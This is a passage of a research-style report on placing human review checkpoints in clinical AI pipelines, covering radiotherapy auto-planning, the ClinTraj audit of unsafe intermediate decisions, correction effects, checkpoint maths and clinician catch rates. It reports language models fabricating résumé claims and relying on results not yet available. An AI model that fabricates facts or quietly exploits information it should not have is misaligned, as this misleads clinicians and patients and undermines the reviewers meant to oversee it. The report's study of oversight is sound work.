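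The Radiation Planning Assistant (RPA), which MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas developed for clinics with few specialists, automates the outlines and the dose plan. *Feasibility and Clinical Acceptability of Automation-Assisted 3D Conformal Radiotherapy Planning* (Muya, Ndumbalo and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the RPA on past cases from the Ocean Road Cancer Institute in Tanzania. The institute began offering three-dimensional treatment in 2018, and planning was slow because it had few staff and many patients, and the technique was hard to learn.

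Users work through web dashboards, each for a single task. According to *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, they approve the service request (which includes the prescription), the CT scan and the outlines, and after each approval the information goes to the planning software. *Leveraging large language models for heuristic usability assessment of medical software* reports that the planning software, the RPA, has been in clinical use for over a year.

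The table compares its stages with those of same-day adaptive treatment, in which a clinic adjusts the plan to the patient's anatomy at each visit. Details vary between adaptive systems.

| Stage | Radiation Planning Assistant | Same-day adaptive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription | A user enters it and approves the request | The oncologist sets it before the first visit |
| Scan | A user uploads a planning scan and approves it | Staff scan the patient on the treatment couch |
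| Outlines | AI draws them; a clinician edits and approves | AI draws them; a clinician edits while the patient waits |
| Dose plan | Software makes it; the clinic reviews it | Software makes a new plan; a clinician chooses between it and the original |
| Physics check | Before the first treatment | Before the beam goes on at that visit |

Even here, some software steps run without a clinician checking between them. In *Replacing manual planning with automatic iterative planning for locally advanced rectal cancer*, planners submit finished outlines. The software then sets up the beams, optimises the plan, calculates the dose and assesses the result before anyone looks at it. A checkpoint after each step would probably add little, because the finished plan shows the dose to every outlined organ.

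### How good the automatic plans are

In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Radiotherapy Contouring and Planning to Improve Global Access* (Court, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), 31 radiation oncologists in six countries rated the RPA's output for 75 cases. For cervical cancer plans based on bony landmarks, 81% of ratings were "usable as-is", and 93% were either that or usable with minor edits. These opinions about finished plans show how often an oncologist would want to change something, but not how long the changes would take or whether the same oncologist would notice a faulty outline on a busy day.

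MD Anderson had used a semi-automated version with its own cervical cancer patients since July 2016. In the workflow that *Fully Automatic Treatment Planning for External-Beam Radiation Therapy* describes, the physician first outlined the target by hand. The software separately shaped the beams from the patient's bones, and the physician then edited the beams to fit the outlines. Because she had already outlined the target, she could compare the software's proposal with a judgment it hadn't influenced, an advantage that g-AMIE's cockpit lacks. The drawback is that she had to do the outlining herself.

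*ARCHERY*, a study protocol for cervical, head and neck, and prostate cancer, also leaves some of the outlining to people. For head and neck cancer, for example, the treating clinician outlines the visible tumour. The RPA then outlines the wider area that may contain cancer cells and the organs at risk, and plans the treatment. Clinicians also make a standard plan from the same scan, and patients receive that one. Local centres don't see the results of the automated plans. This design protects patients and allows a fair comparison of the plans, but it can't show how treating clinicians would correct the AI's work.

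### Reviewing while the patient lies on the couch

Same-day adaptive treatment exists because organs move. A plan from last week's scan may be wrong today if the bladder is fuller or the bowel has shifted. With the patient on the treatment couch, staff take a new scan and the software outlines the organs. A clinician corrects the outlines, and the software produces a new plan. It also calculates the dose the original plan would deliver to today's anatomy, so the clinician can choose the better plan. Treatment begins after a physics check.

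The patient has to lie still during all this, but her organs keep moving. Suppose her bladder is roughly a sphere with a radius of 4 cm, holds about 268 ml, and fills at 3 ml a minute. After 20 minutes it holds 328 ml, and its wall has moved outward by nearly 3 mm. Five minutes of editing would add about 0.7 mm of that movement. If a clinician spends those five minutes shifting the outline by half a millimetre, the outline may fit the bladder less well than if treatment had started five minutes earlier with the unedited one.

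Clinicians therefore have a good reason, apart from automation bias, to leave small errors alone, but the same pressure applies to large errors. A reasonable compromise is to concentrate on the outlines next to the target, where the dose changes steeply, and spend less time on organs further away. Staff can also take another quick scan before treatment to see how far the anatomy has moved.

The original plan makes it easier for the clinician to reject the new one. If she distrusts the new plan, she can often treat the patient with the original at the same visit, provided it still gives an acceptable dose. In g-AMIE's design, refusing to sign means another consultation, with more work for a physician and a delay for the patient. The reviewer therefore has a reason to sign a message she doubts, even though no patient is waiting on a treatment couch.

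### What each design can measure

The MD Anderson researchers used two measures, both in millimetres, to compare the software's beam shapes with the physicians' edited versions. Mean surface distance is the average gap between the two boundaries. Hausdorff distance is the largest gap, measured from each point on either boundary to the nearest point on the other.

The Hausdorff distance and the mean distance can rank errors in opposite orders. If the AI draws the same spherical bladder 2 mm too small all round, both distances are 2 mm. If it draws the bladder perfectly except for a bulge that sticks out by 10 mm, the Hausdorff distance is 10 mm, but the mean is only about 0.1 mm because the bulge covers so little of the surface. The second error may be far more dangerous if the bulge lies beside the tumour.

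Distance alone therefore doesn't show whether an edit was worth making. To find out, a researcher can make one plan from the AI's outlines and another from the corrected ones, then calculate the dose each plan delivers to the corrected organs. If the doses barely differ, the edit made little difference to the treatment. This assumes that the corrected outline is right, but oncologists often disagree about where a target ends.

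A SOAP note has no equivalent of a dose calculation. Software can count the words a physician changed, but adding the word "apixaban" may matter more than deleting ten lines of repetition. Vedadi and colleagues had to ask physicians whether edits improved the notes, and editors and raters often disagreed. The closest equivalent would be to rerun the assessment and plan from the corrected history and see whether the recommendations change. The study by Vedadi and colleagues describes physicians editing each section by hand, so a physician who adds a missing drug to the history must also remember to change the plan.

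## Unsafe intermediate steps and what a correction does to the steps after it

Chen and colleagues studied what a correction does by letting an AI system continue from it and examining the system's next decisions. Their procedure, ClinTraj, replays old patient records step by step and asks the system for a decision at each step. They call these steps "checkpoints", although no clinician pauses the system to approve anything.

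### Replaying 300 cases

The researchers used 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 cardiology admissions from MIMIC-IV (a database of de-identified American hospital records) and 108 exam-style cases from ASCENT, the benchmark by Choi and colleagues. In the hospital cases, the first decision point is admission, and each later day with new results adds another. At each point, the system sees the evidence available by then and its own earlier decisions, but not the treating doctors' opinions. It must list suspected diagnoses, choose tests and treatments, and say where the patient should go next.

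The researchers tested seven systems on the Chinese cases. They tested only the four that ran on their own machines on the other two sets, partly because the terms for MIMIC-IV don't allow its text to be sent to public model services.

Raters split each decision into elements and scored them on two scales, which run in opposite directions:

| Score | Clinical validity | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
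| 0 | Unacceptable on the evidence available | None foreseeable |
| 1 | Suboptimal but defensible | Minor or easily reversed |
| 2 | Acceptable | Clinically significant, such as avoidable deterioration |
| 3 | (not used) | Life-threatening or permanent |

Each decision gets the lowest validity score and the highest harm score among its elements, and a harm score of 2 or 3 makes it "potentially unsafe". Recommending naproxen for a patient known to take apixaban would probably score 0 for validity and at least 2 for harm. An omission counts only if the missing action was already due or the system explicitly declined it. The harm is hypothetical because no patient received any of the advice.

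An AI judge, the language model Qwen3.8-27B, scored every decision. Clinicians then rescored a sample of 300 complete runs, containing 1,372 decisions, and the researchers weighted the results to represent all 1,289 runs. Three annotators from a pool of ten with clinical backgrounds rated each decision, and the median became the reference score. If their scores were far apart or one of them disputed a critical action, a senior physician decided. The three senior physicians also co-authored the study. Everyone who rated the decisions knew the patient's final diagnosis, which makes missed risks easier to spot but can introduce hindsight bias.

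The replay hid later results from the systems, which would otherwise have used them. In a side experiment on the Chinese cases, five systems received the complete record from the start. According to the AI judge, 51.2% of their intermediate decisions explicitly relied on results that did not yet exist at that point in the case. Their final diagnoses were no better, but the share of runs with an unacceptable decision rose from 55.3% to 88.7%.

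### Risky decisions before an acceptable diagnosis

Of the Chinese hospital runs that ended in an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one potentially unsafe decision (95% confidence interval 42.9% to 66.9%). The figure was 76.2% for MIMIC-IV (59.5% to 87.5%) and 39.6% for ASCENT (25.8% to 55.3%).

These three figures aren't directly comparable. If we count only the three single-model systems that ran on every source, the Chinese figure rises to 63.6%. ASCENT cases are also shorter, averaging 2.7 decision points compared with 5.8 for MIMIC-IV, so a system has fewer chances to go wrong.

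A "potentially unsafe" decision also isn't necessarily an unacceptable one. Only 24.8% of the same Chinese runs contained an unacceptable decision, so in at least 30% of the runs, the system made a potentially unsafe decision even though all its intermediate decisions were at least defensible. Doctors also make defensible decisions that carry serious risks, and the audit didn't score the treating doctors, so we can't tell whether they would have done better.

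GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest performer, reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs, and 35.2% of those runs included a potentially unsafe decision. The researchers estimated both figures partly from clinicians' ratings of other systems' runs with similar AI-judge scores. The AI judge's own figure for unsafe decisions was 43.3%. It falls to 6.7% when counting only harm from elements the judge also rated unacceptable, so most of the risk the judge flagged in this model came from elements it had not rated unacceptable.

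Gemma-3-27B reached acceptable diagnoses more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but more of its successful runs included a potentially unsafe decision.

The most common failure in the Chinese cases was leaving out an urgent action, at 42.0% of the failures clinicians identified, followed by settling on a diagnosis too early, at 15.0%. Omissions were also the most common type of severe error in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI advice in single consultations. They made up more than 80% of these errors, according to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026).

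### Disagreement about harm

The AI judge rated 50.0% of all decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the clinicians' reference scores. When the judge rated the harm severe, the clinicians chose a lower level 71.0% of the time.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between the judge and the reference scores was 0.54 for the final diagnosis, 0.28 for unacceptable decisions and 0.21 for potentially unsafe ones.

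The clinicians agreed only slightly better with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that allows for changing groups of raters, was 0.63 for the final diagnosis, 0.28 for validity and 0.23 for harm. In a separate pilot, all ten annotators rated the same 50 suspected errors. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.16 on whether a decision was potentially unsafe and 0.04, barely above chance, on whether it was unacceptable.

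The judge's score is therefore low partly because there was no firm clinical consensus for it to match. For the same reason, the 55.2% depends heavily on where these clinicians drew the line between minor and significant harm. The confidence interval accounts for the sampling of runs, but another panel of clinicians could give a figure outside it.

### One error and four ways to continue

In the second experiment, the researchers held each run fixed up to the first error the AI judge had flagged, then let the same system continue for two more decisions in four versions. In the first, the system received no feedback. In the second, it received a bare rejection, which said only that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider. In the third, it received a structured correction that named the problem, gave the right action and the reason for it, listed acceptable next steps and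 withdrew any false facts. In the fourth, it received the same correction in ordinary prose.

Clinicians rated 150 of these events, 50 from each source, without knowing which feedback the system had received. "Defensible recovery" means that the error was gone at the next decision, and that this decision was at least defensible, with no potentially unsafe part. The last row includes only new problems that were unrelated to the original error and appeared within two decisions.

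| Outcome (95% interval) | Bare rejection | Structured correction | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original error resolved | 24.8% (18.0–33.1) | 73.6% (65.2–80.6) | 48.8 (38.9–58.7) |
| Defensible recovery | 15.0% (10.0–22.0) | 56.0% (47.0–64.0) | 41.0 (31.4–50.6) |
| New potentially unsafe problem | 19.7% (13.6–27.6) | 30.2% (22.8–38.8) | 10.5 (1.9–19.1) |

The systems resolved 24.0% of the errors with no feedback, so a bare rejection added almost nothing. Some errors presumably disappear because new results arrive or the system orders an overdue test a day late. The prose correction resolved 72.6%, so the format of the correction made little difference.

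But only 39.6% of the structured corrections led to a safe recovery, meaning that the system resolved the error, made a defensible next decision and introduced no new unsafe problem within two decisions. (A simple calculation for 150 events gives an interval of about 32% to 48%.) After another 21.4%, the system fixed the error and then made a new, potentially unsafe one.

According to the appendices, a language model, not a clinician, drafted these corrections from the evidence available at the time, the faulty decision and the AI judge's description of the error. The annotators considered 72.0% of them clinically valid. Because the judge had access to the final diagnosis, its description may have included a hint that a reviewer at a live checkpoint wouldn't have, although the researchers screened the drafts against later evidence. A hurried clinician's one-line comment might well do worse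 than 73.6%.

The annotators confirmed only 84 of the 150 supposed errors. In the other 66, the system may have received a correction for a decision that didn't need one. But on the 84 confirmed errors alone, a correction's advantage over a bare rejection was slightly larger, at 54 points, and the excess of new unsafe problems was about the same, at 11.

In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in mostly non-medical tasks. On questions requiring specialist knowledge, models told only that they had failed then met 34.4% of the requirements they had missed, compared with 36.5% for models that tried again from scratch. With a critique from a model that had access to the grading criteria, the figure rose to 73.8%, but with a critique from a model that lacked access, it was only 36.8%. A comment therefore seems to help only if it contains information the model couldn't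 infer on its own.

Yen and colleagues found an exception in programming tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 17 to 26 points from bare failure messages and could reason about why its code had failed. Weaker models may instead repeat their errors. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models that saw a failed software command in their own transcript became more likely to write the same command again.

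The ClinTraj experiment mostly tested weaker models. The clinicians' 150 events came from a pool of 508, at least 403 of which involved systems built on Gemma-3-27B, MedGemma-27B or HuatuoGPT-o1-7B. A current frontier model might respond better to a bare rejection than these models did.

### Why corrected runs developed new problems

Chen and colleagues think that the systems kept applying corrections after the evidence had changed. Suppose the reviewer tells the clinic's pipeline to hold the woman's apixaban until tests have ruled out a bleed. The correction is reasonable at the time, but the tests find no bleeding and the model keeps repeating "hold apixaban", which leaves her without protection against a stroke.

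Their main evidence is that claims unsupported by the current evidence made up 21.0% of the new unsafe problems after a structured correction and 13.0% after a bare rejection. That is roughly 6.3% of all corrected events (21.0% of 30.2%) and 2.6% of rejected ones, a difference that accounts for less than 4 of the 10.5 extra percentage points. The true share could be larger, because a rater might classify the apixaban mistake as a medication error instead of an unsupported claim, or smaller, because nobody traced the unsupported claims back to the corrections.

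The timing gives little support to the theory that corrections gradually go out of date. In the AI judge's scores for the Chinese cases, new unsafe problems appeared by the next decision in 28.9% of corrected runs, compared with 13.3% of runs given a bare rejection. Within two decisions the figures were 45.1% and 28.3%, so the gap grew only from 15.6 to 16.8 points. We would expect a larger increase if the theory were right, although some new evidence arrives before the first of the two decisions.

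Faulty corrections are another possible cause. The annotators judged that 9.0% of the corrections introduced a new risk. Chen and colleagues treat this as too few to matter much, but if most of those corrections led to a new unsafe problem, they could account for most of the 10.5-point gap. The published figures don't show how often that happened.

A model may also introduce a new error while fixing the original one. Yen and colleagues found that revisions that addressed all the feedback often still failed because they broke a requirement the previous attempt had met. Similarly, a clinical model that rewrites its plan around a corrected drug could drop a blood test it had already ordered.

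Corrections may not add harm in every setting. In the AI judge's scores for ASCENT, new unsafe problems followed 68.2% of structured corrections and 67.9% of runs with no feedback. For the Chinese cases, the figures were 45.1% and 28.6%.

### Better corrections at a live checkpoint

A clinic can act on some of this without knowing the cause. The clearest change is to ask reviewers, when they click reject, what is wrong and what the output should have been. They can answer in free text, which worked as well as the structured version. A reviewer who senses a problem but can't name it should escalate the case.

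The comment should also be specific. Choi and colleagues planted faulty earlier diagnoses in 75 cases and gave the cases to a model they had fine-tuned on clinicians' stepwise answers. The model's F1 score was 0.63 when the planted diagnosis was unrelated to the case and 0.15 when it was too broad. "Possible bleeding problem" may therefore be a poor correction if the reviewer means "rule out bleeding into the knee".

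Each correction should have an expiry condition, such as "hold apixaban until tests rule out a bleed, then decide again". The software should store the condition and flag the instruction when the result arrives. Leaving this to the model is risky. In *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), AI agents acted on outdated stored facts even when the right answer was available to them. *STALE* (2026) found that models could recognise a memory as outdated and still fail to apply the update. Neither study was clinical, but a stored correction creates much the same problem.

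The clinic should also review the next stage's output after any correction, even if its selection rule would normally let that output through. The reviewer has to read the whole output, because checking only that the original error is gone would miss the new problems that followed 21.4% of the corrections in the audit. For instance, if she has just restored apixaban to the summary, she should check that the new plan omits naproxen and still includes the blood count. Nobody has tested whether expiry conditions or a second review would reduce new unsafe decisions.

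## Where to place checkpoints

A clinician at a checkpoint can fix a wrong output but can also introduce an error into a correct one, so adding checkpoints can make a pipeline less accurate.

### When one checkpoint helps

Suppose a stage gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong. A reviewer catches and fixes a share *d* of the wrong outputs. She also spoils a share *f* of the correct ones, for instance by deleting a drug the patient really takes. After her review the error rate is

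*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term counts the errors she misses, and the second counts the errors she introduces. The checkpoint helps only if their sum is less than *e*, that is, if *e* > *f*/(*d* + *f*).

With hypothetical values of *d* = 70% and *f* = 2%, review lowers a stage's error rate from 5% to 3.4%, but raises it from 2% to about 2.6%. The break-even point is an error rate of about 2.8% before review, so a checkpoint that reduced errors when the clinic installed it can raise the error rate once the AI improves, even if the reviewer's performance stays the same.

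This treats all errors as equally bad. If a missed error does *h* times as much harm as a spoiled output, the break-even point becomes *f*/(*hd* + *f*). With *h* = 5 it drops to about 0.6%, so the checkpoint is worth keeping even for a much more accurate stage. But a spoil rate of 2% may be optimistic. In the g-AMIE trial, raters thought the overseers' edits made the diagnoses worse in 13 of 60 cases.

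### Four checkpoints or one final check

If each of the clinic's four stages has a 5% error rate, about 18.5% of cases contain an error when no one reviews them. A checkpoint after every stage cuts each stage's error rate to 3.4%, which leaves an error in 12.9% of cases (1 − 0.966⁴). A single check at the end leaves an error in 7.2% of cases (0.185 × 0.3 + 0.815 × 0.02), provided the reviewer is equally good at finding errors inherited from earlier stages.

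The final check performs better mostly because the reviewer has only one chance per case to introduce an error, compared with four under stage checks. With these numbers, stage checks perform better only if the final reviewer catches fewer than about 39% of the faulty cases.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally harmful, and that each stage reviewer judges only the new work. It also assumes that a final reviewer who spots a problem repairs everything wrong with the case. The most doubtful assumption is that she spoils only 2% of correct cases, although she has four stages' work in front of her. The result changes a good deal with the spoil rate:

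| Spoil rate | Check after every stage | One final check | Stage checks win if the final reviewer catches fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% at any review | 12.9% | 7.2% | 39% |
| 2% at a stage check, 7.8% at the final check | 12.9% | 11.9% | 64% |
| Zero | 5.9% | 5.6% | 68% |

The 7.8% in the second row is what she would spoil if each of the four outputs carried its own 2% risk.

### Errors that later stages hide

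In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) measured how much harder errors become to find as they move through an automated pipeline that turns company filings into financial reports. They planted 346 wrong numbers after the first of four stages, then asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious claims in each stage's output without seeing the filings. It caught 72.0% of the errors at the first stage, 60.4% at the second, 53.2% at the third and 50.9% in the finished report. By then, a wrong cost figure might have been turned into a percentage change and included in a confidently worded sentence.

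The 50.9% catch rate is between the 39% and 64% thresholds, so even a drop this large doesn't show which arrangement is better. Part of the drop may also come from numbers that later stages left out. In a second version of the pipeline, with no checks, only 60.7% of the planted errors remained at the end.

Singh and Pawar argue strongly for early checks. With automated checks after each stage, 16.2% of errors survived, compared with 58.4% with a check at the end. But their end check could only detect errors, and nothing in the pipeline could act on what it found, so it was unlikely to do better than no check. They also planted every error straight after stage one, which favours whichever check comes first. The experiment shows that early automated checks can work well, but it doesn't fairly compare them with a final reviewer who can send a case back.

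Omissions can be harder to notice later than wrong numbers. In *meta-pipe*, a study that the software wrongly screens out is missing from every later analysis, and someone reading the finished review has no reason to suspect it exists. The missing apixaban is the same kind of error. A final reviewer who sees only the plan and the message may have almost no chance of catching it.

### Incomplete repairs and shared mistakes

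The calculation also assumes that a reviewer who catches an error leaves a correct output behind. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026) shows how optimistic this assumption can be. A language model rewrote fictional résumés to suit job advertisements, and a human reviewer corrected 60 of the rewrites against a list of true claims before the next stage used them. Review cut the average number of fabrications per résumé by 59%, from 6.88 to 2.82. But only 14 of the 58 résumés that contained fabrications (24%) had none after review. If the next stage needs a fully correct input, the relevant *d* is 24%.

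The reviewer removed all six invented identities but only about half of the plausible new claims. Only two rewrites were clean before review, and the review introduced an error into one of them. Two cases are far too few to estimate *f*. Takano was the only reviewer and had a better reference list than most clinicians will have.

The same study tested an easier remedy, instructing the model not to add unsupported facts. This reduced fabrications by 86%, more than the human review did, but half the résumés still contained at least one. A clinic should probably try such fixes before adding a checkpoint, because they may bring the stage's error rate below the break-even point.

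Two reviewers may also miss the same things. If each misses 30% of errors independently, together they miss 9%, but if both rely on the same incomplete medication list, together they may still miss close to 30%. A second checkpoint is much more useful when its reviewer looks at different evidence.

Reviewers that resemble the system they check can also reject too many correct answers. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), language models reviewed answers to 100 problems. A model that reviewed its own answers flagged 85% of the wrong ones but also rejected 35% of the correct ones, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from another model family rejected only 2% of the correct answers and raised accuracy from 52% to 64%. The self-reviewer also repaired answers badly, and a clinic that measured only the catch rate would miss both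 weaknesses.

### What factories learned about inspection

Operations researchers have studied a similar problem since the 1960s, which is where to inspect products along a factory's production line. Lindsay and Bishop showed in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964) that the total cost of inspection and scrap is lowest when the factory inspects either everything or nothing at each point. Roughly, this is because if the items at a point are alike and inspecting one saves more than it costs, the same is true of the next.

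Patients differ in risk, so a clinic would have to apply this result separately to each risk group. Holding every new anti-inflammatory order for patients over 70 is one such all-or-nothing rule. Random samples are still useful because a clinic needs them to find out its error rate, whereas Lindsay and Bishop took the defect rate as given.

Trippi (1968), in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, worked through an imaginary assembly line with 48 stages. Each stage caused a repairable fault in 5% of items and an irreparable one in 2%. For a batch of 1,000 items, faults and inspections together cost as follows:

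| Number of inspections | Total cost |
|---|---|
| None | $19,386 |
| One, at the end | $4,548 |
| Two | $3,775 |
| Four (the cheapest) | $3,580 |
| Eight | $3,662 |

A single final inspection achieved about 94% of the possible saving. Beyond that, the exact number and positions of inspections made little difference. Trippi expected a final inspection to be worthwhile in most real factories, unless defects were very rare and did little damage.

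The early inspections paid for themselves mainly because they stopped the factory from spending money on items it would later scrap. When Trippi made each stage more expensive than the last, the best number of inspections rose from four to 18. This argument applies poorly to a pipeline of language models, where running the later stages on a faulty summary wastes little beyond computing time. It applies better to radiotherapy, where people may do skilled work based on the approved outlines.

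Trippi gives another reason for early inspection, which does apply to the clinic's pipeline. A fault inside an appliance may be easy to test for before a worker fits the outer casing, and impossible afterwards. The summary has the same effect as the casing, because no later stage reads the patient's record.

Much of this research assumes perfect inspectors, which no clinic has. *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006) classified 58 papers on inspection strategy and counted 32 that assumed inspectors never make mistakes and 19 that allowed for both missed defects and wrongly rejected items. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* (Ballou and Pazer, 1982) found that under some conditions inspectors' error rates change both the best number of inspections and the best places for them. *Location and sequencing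 of imperfect inspection operations in serial multi-stage production systems* (Raz and Kaspi, 1991) also allowed for repairs that go wrong, which brings the theory closer to medicine, where a correction can lead to new unsafe decisions.

Other industries offer similar practical advice. *When to Inspect!* lists rules from a 1994 review by Tang and Tang, such as inspecting after steps that often go wrong, before expensive steps and before steps that cover up faults. A National Academies report on construction quality gives special attention to work that will be hard to reach or laborious to repair later.

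### Two checkpoints for the clinic

The most important checkpoint belongs just before the first action the clinic can't easily undo. In this pipeline, that action is releasing the prescription and the message after stage four. If the clinic let stage three order tests or stop drugs automatically, the checkpoint would have to come before those actions. If an output is easy to reverse, clinicians can review it after it takes effect.

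Errors also become much harder to correct at that point. Correcting a draft takes some computing time and a few minutes of review, but a patient who has started taking naproxen may need a blood test, and the drug may already have harmed her.

The second checkpoint belongs after stage one, the last point where a reviewer would naturally compare the summary with the record. She needs the record open. Suppose that without it she corrects only 10% of faulty summaries and introduces errors into 2% of correct ones. The share of summaries with errors would then rise from 5% to 6.4%, and the clinic would do better without that checkpoint.

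Stages two and three don't need their own checkpoints unless they turn out to be unusually unreliable. The clinician can still see their errors before anything leaves the pipeline, if the final screen shows the list of diagnoses and the plan beside the prescription.

To see what the first checkpoint adds, suppose the final reviewer catches only 10% of cases with an error from stage one, because the summary hides it, and 70% of the other faulty cases. Stages two to four each err 5% of the time, and the reviewer after stage one has the record and catches 70%. The spoil rate is 2% at each checkpoint. The table gives the share of cases that still contain an error:

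| Checkpoints | Stage one errs in 5% of cases | Stage one errs in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 31.4% |
| After stage one only | 17.2% | 20.8% |
| Before release only | 10.2% | 22.8% |
| Both | 8.8% | 12.4% |

If summaries are fairly reliable, the early checkpoint adds little to the final one. If one summary in five has a serious error, the early checkpoint nearly halves the number of faulty cases that get through. The clinic therefore needs to measure how often stage one makes errors that could change a patient's care before it decides whether to use an early checkpoint.

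Dr Shah caught the missing apixaban at the final check only because she opened the cardiology letter. If she had compared the prescription only with the summary, she would probably have missed the omission again.

### No clinical comparison yet

A limited search of PubMed and arXiv found no clinical study that compares stage-by-stage review with a single final review. *TNM-Accountable Whole-Body 3-Dimensional Fluorodeoxyglucose Positron Emission Tomography/Computed Tomography Report Drafting*, the closest match, describes a two-stage system that drafts reports on PET/CT scans for lung cancer. It suggests that physicians review the structured findings from the first stage, then the written report, and that the software flag any disagreement between the two. Nobody has yet tested this workflow with physicians.

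A direct comparison would need roughly 7,500 cases in each group to distinguish the 10.2% and 8.8% in the table with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. A simulation that planted an omission in every summary would need only a few dozen cases, but reviewers who keep finding errors may become more alert than they would be in a clinic where 19 out of 20 summaries are fine.

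## How often clinicians catch the errors put in front of them

The calculations for the clinic assumed that a reviewer catches 70% of faulty outputs. The two most direct measurements are much lower, at about 33% in a simulation and 42% in working clinics.

The difference matters for the checkpoint after stage one. If Dr Shah corrects a third of the faulty summaries but introduces errors into 2% of the correct ones, her review raises the share of faulty summaries from 5% to about 5.2%. The checkpoint may still be worth having, because missing a blood thinner probably does more harm than an error she introduces. If a missed error does five times as much harm as an introduced one, her review reduces overall harm when more than about 1.2% of the summaries she receives are faulty.

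### Four faulty replies in a simulated inbox

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each physician saw 18 messages with drafts, and four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians corrected the errors before "sending" the replies. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts.

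For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians failed to fix the error, and the average implies that no more than 14 did, so the result doesn't come from one unusually hard draft. One physician fixed all four, but that may have been luck. Even if all 20 had the same one-in-three chance of fixing each draft, there would be a 22% chance that at least one would fix all four.

In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

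Four drafts are a small sample of the errors a model can make, and physicians may read less carefully when no real patient will receive the reply. But more than one draft in five was faulty, and if errors are rarer in practice, physicians may be less alert to them than they were in the simulation.

### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

The second figure comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to comment on a clinician's notes during the visit.

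For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%). Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final documentation and 48 (42%, with a simple 95% interval of about 33% to 51%) did not. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that inappropriate drugs were the most common type of harmful advice, followed by missing a critical diagnosis, and that follow-up confirmed no resulting harm to patients.

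The 42% is only a rough catch rate. Some of the 67 recommendations may have repeated a mistake already in the clinician's note, so the AI didn't introduce it. Clinicians may also have kept some of the 48 out of the record simply by not reading them. The version in use in 2024 ran only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters.

The count also depends on who defines harm. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases from early in the same version's deployment and found no unsafe advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of that result would be roughly 1 in 3,000. So the two groups of reviewers probably used different standards, unless the early cases were much easier.

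### Measuring the pull of wrong advice

Researchers can also measure automation bias by comparing how well clinicians perform with correct and incorrect advice. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of even experienced radiologists.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial designed to measure automation bias in physicians using ChatGPT-4o. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compares erroneous with error-free advice among AI-trained physicians who can choose whether to use the model. Chen and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that clinicians can be swayed by erroneous advice.

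A drop in accuracy doesn't always mean that the AI's error would have passed a checkpoint. A physician who rejects the AI's wrong diagnosis but then chooses a different wrong one scores badly in such a trial, even though she stopped the AI's error.

### When the AI checks the clinician

The best evidence that a second check improves care comes from a later version of AI Consult, in which the AI checks the clinician's decisions for mistakes, rather than the reverse. The tool runs in the background whenever the clinician finishes an important field. A green mark means no concern. The clinician can choose whether to open a yellow bell but must read and acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

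Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians rated the records:

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Investigations | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
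| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

The last row implies that raters found treatment errors in roughly 55% of visits without the tool and 48% with it. Many of the errors counted were presumably minor.

The raters worked from the clinicians' documentation, and the tool prompts clinicians to document more, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Employees of Penda, Nairobi County and OpenAI, which makes the model behind the tool, wrote the study.

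A randomized trial in 16 Penda clinics supports a more cautious conclusion. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomized 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The odds that the notes showed an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. These figures make a large benefit to patients unlikely, but a small one is possible.

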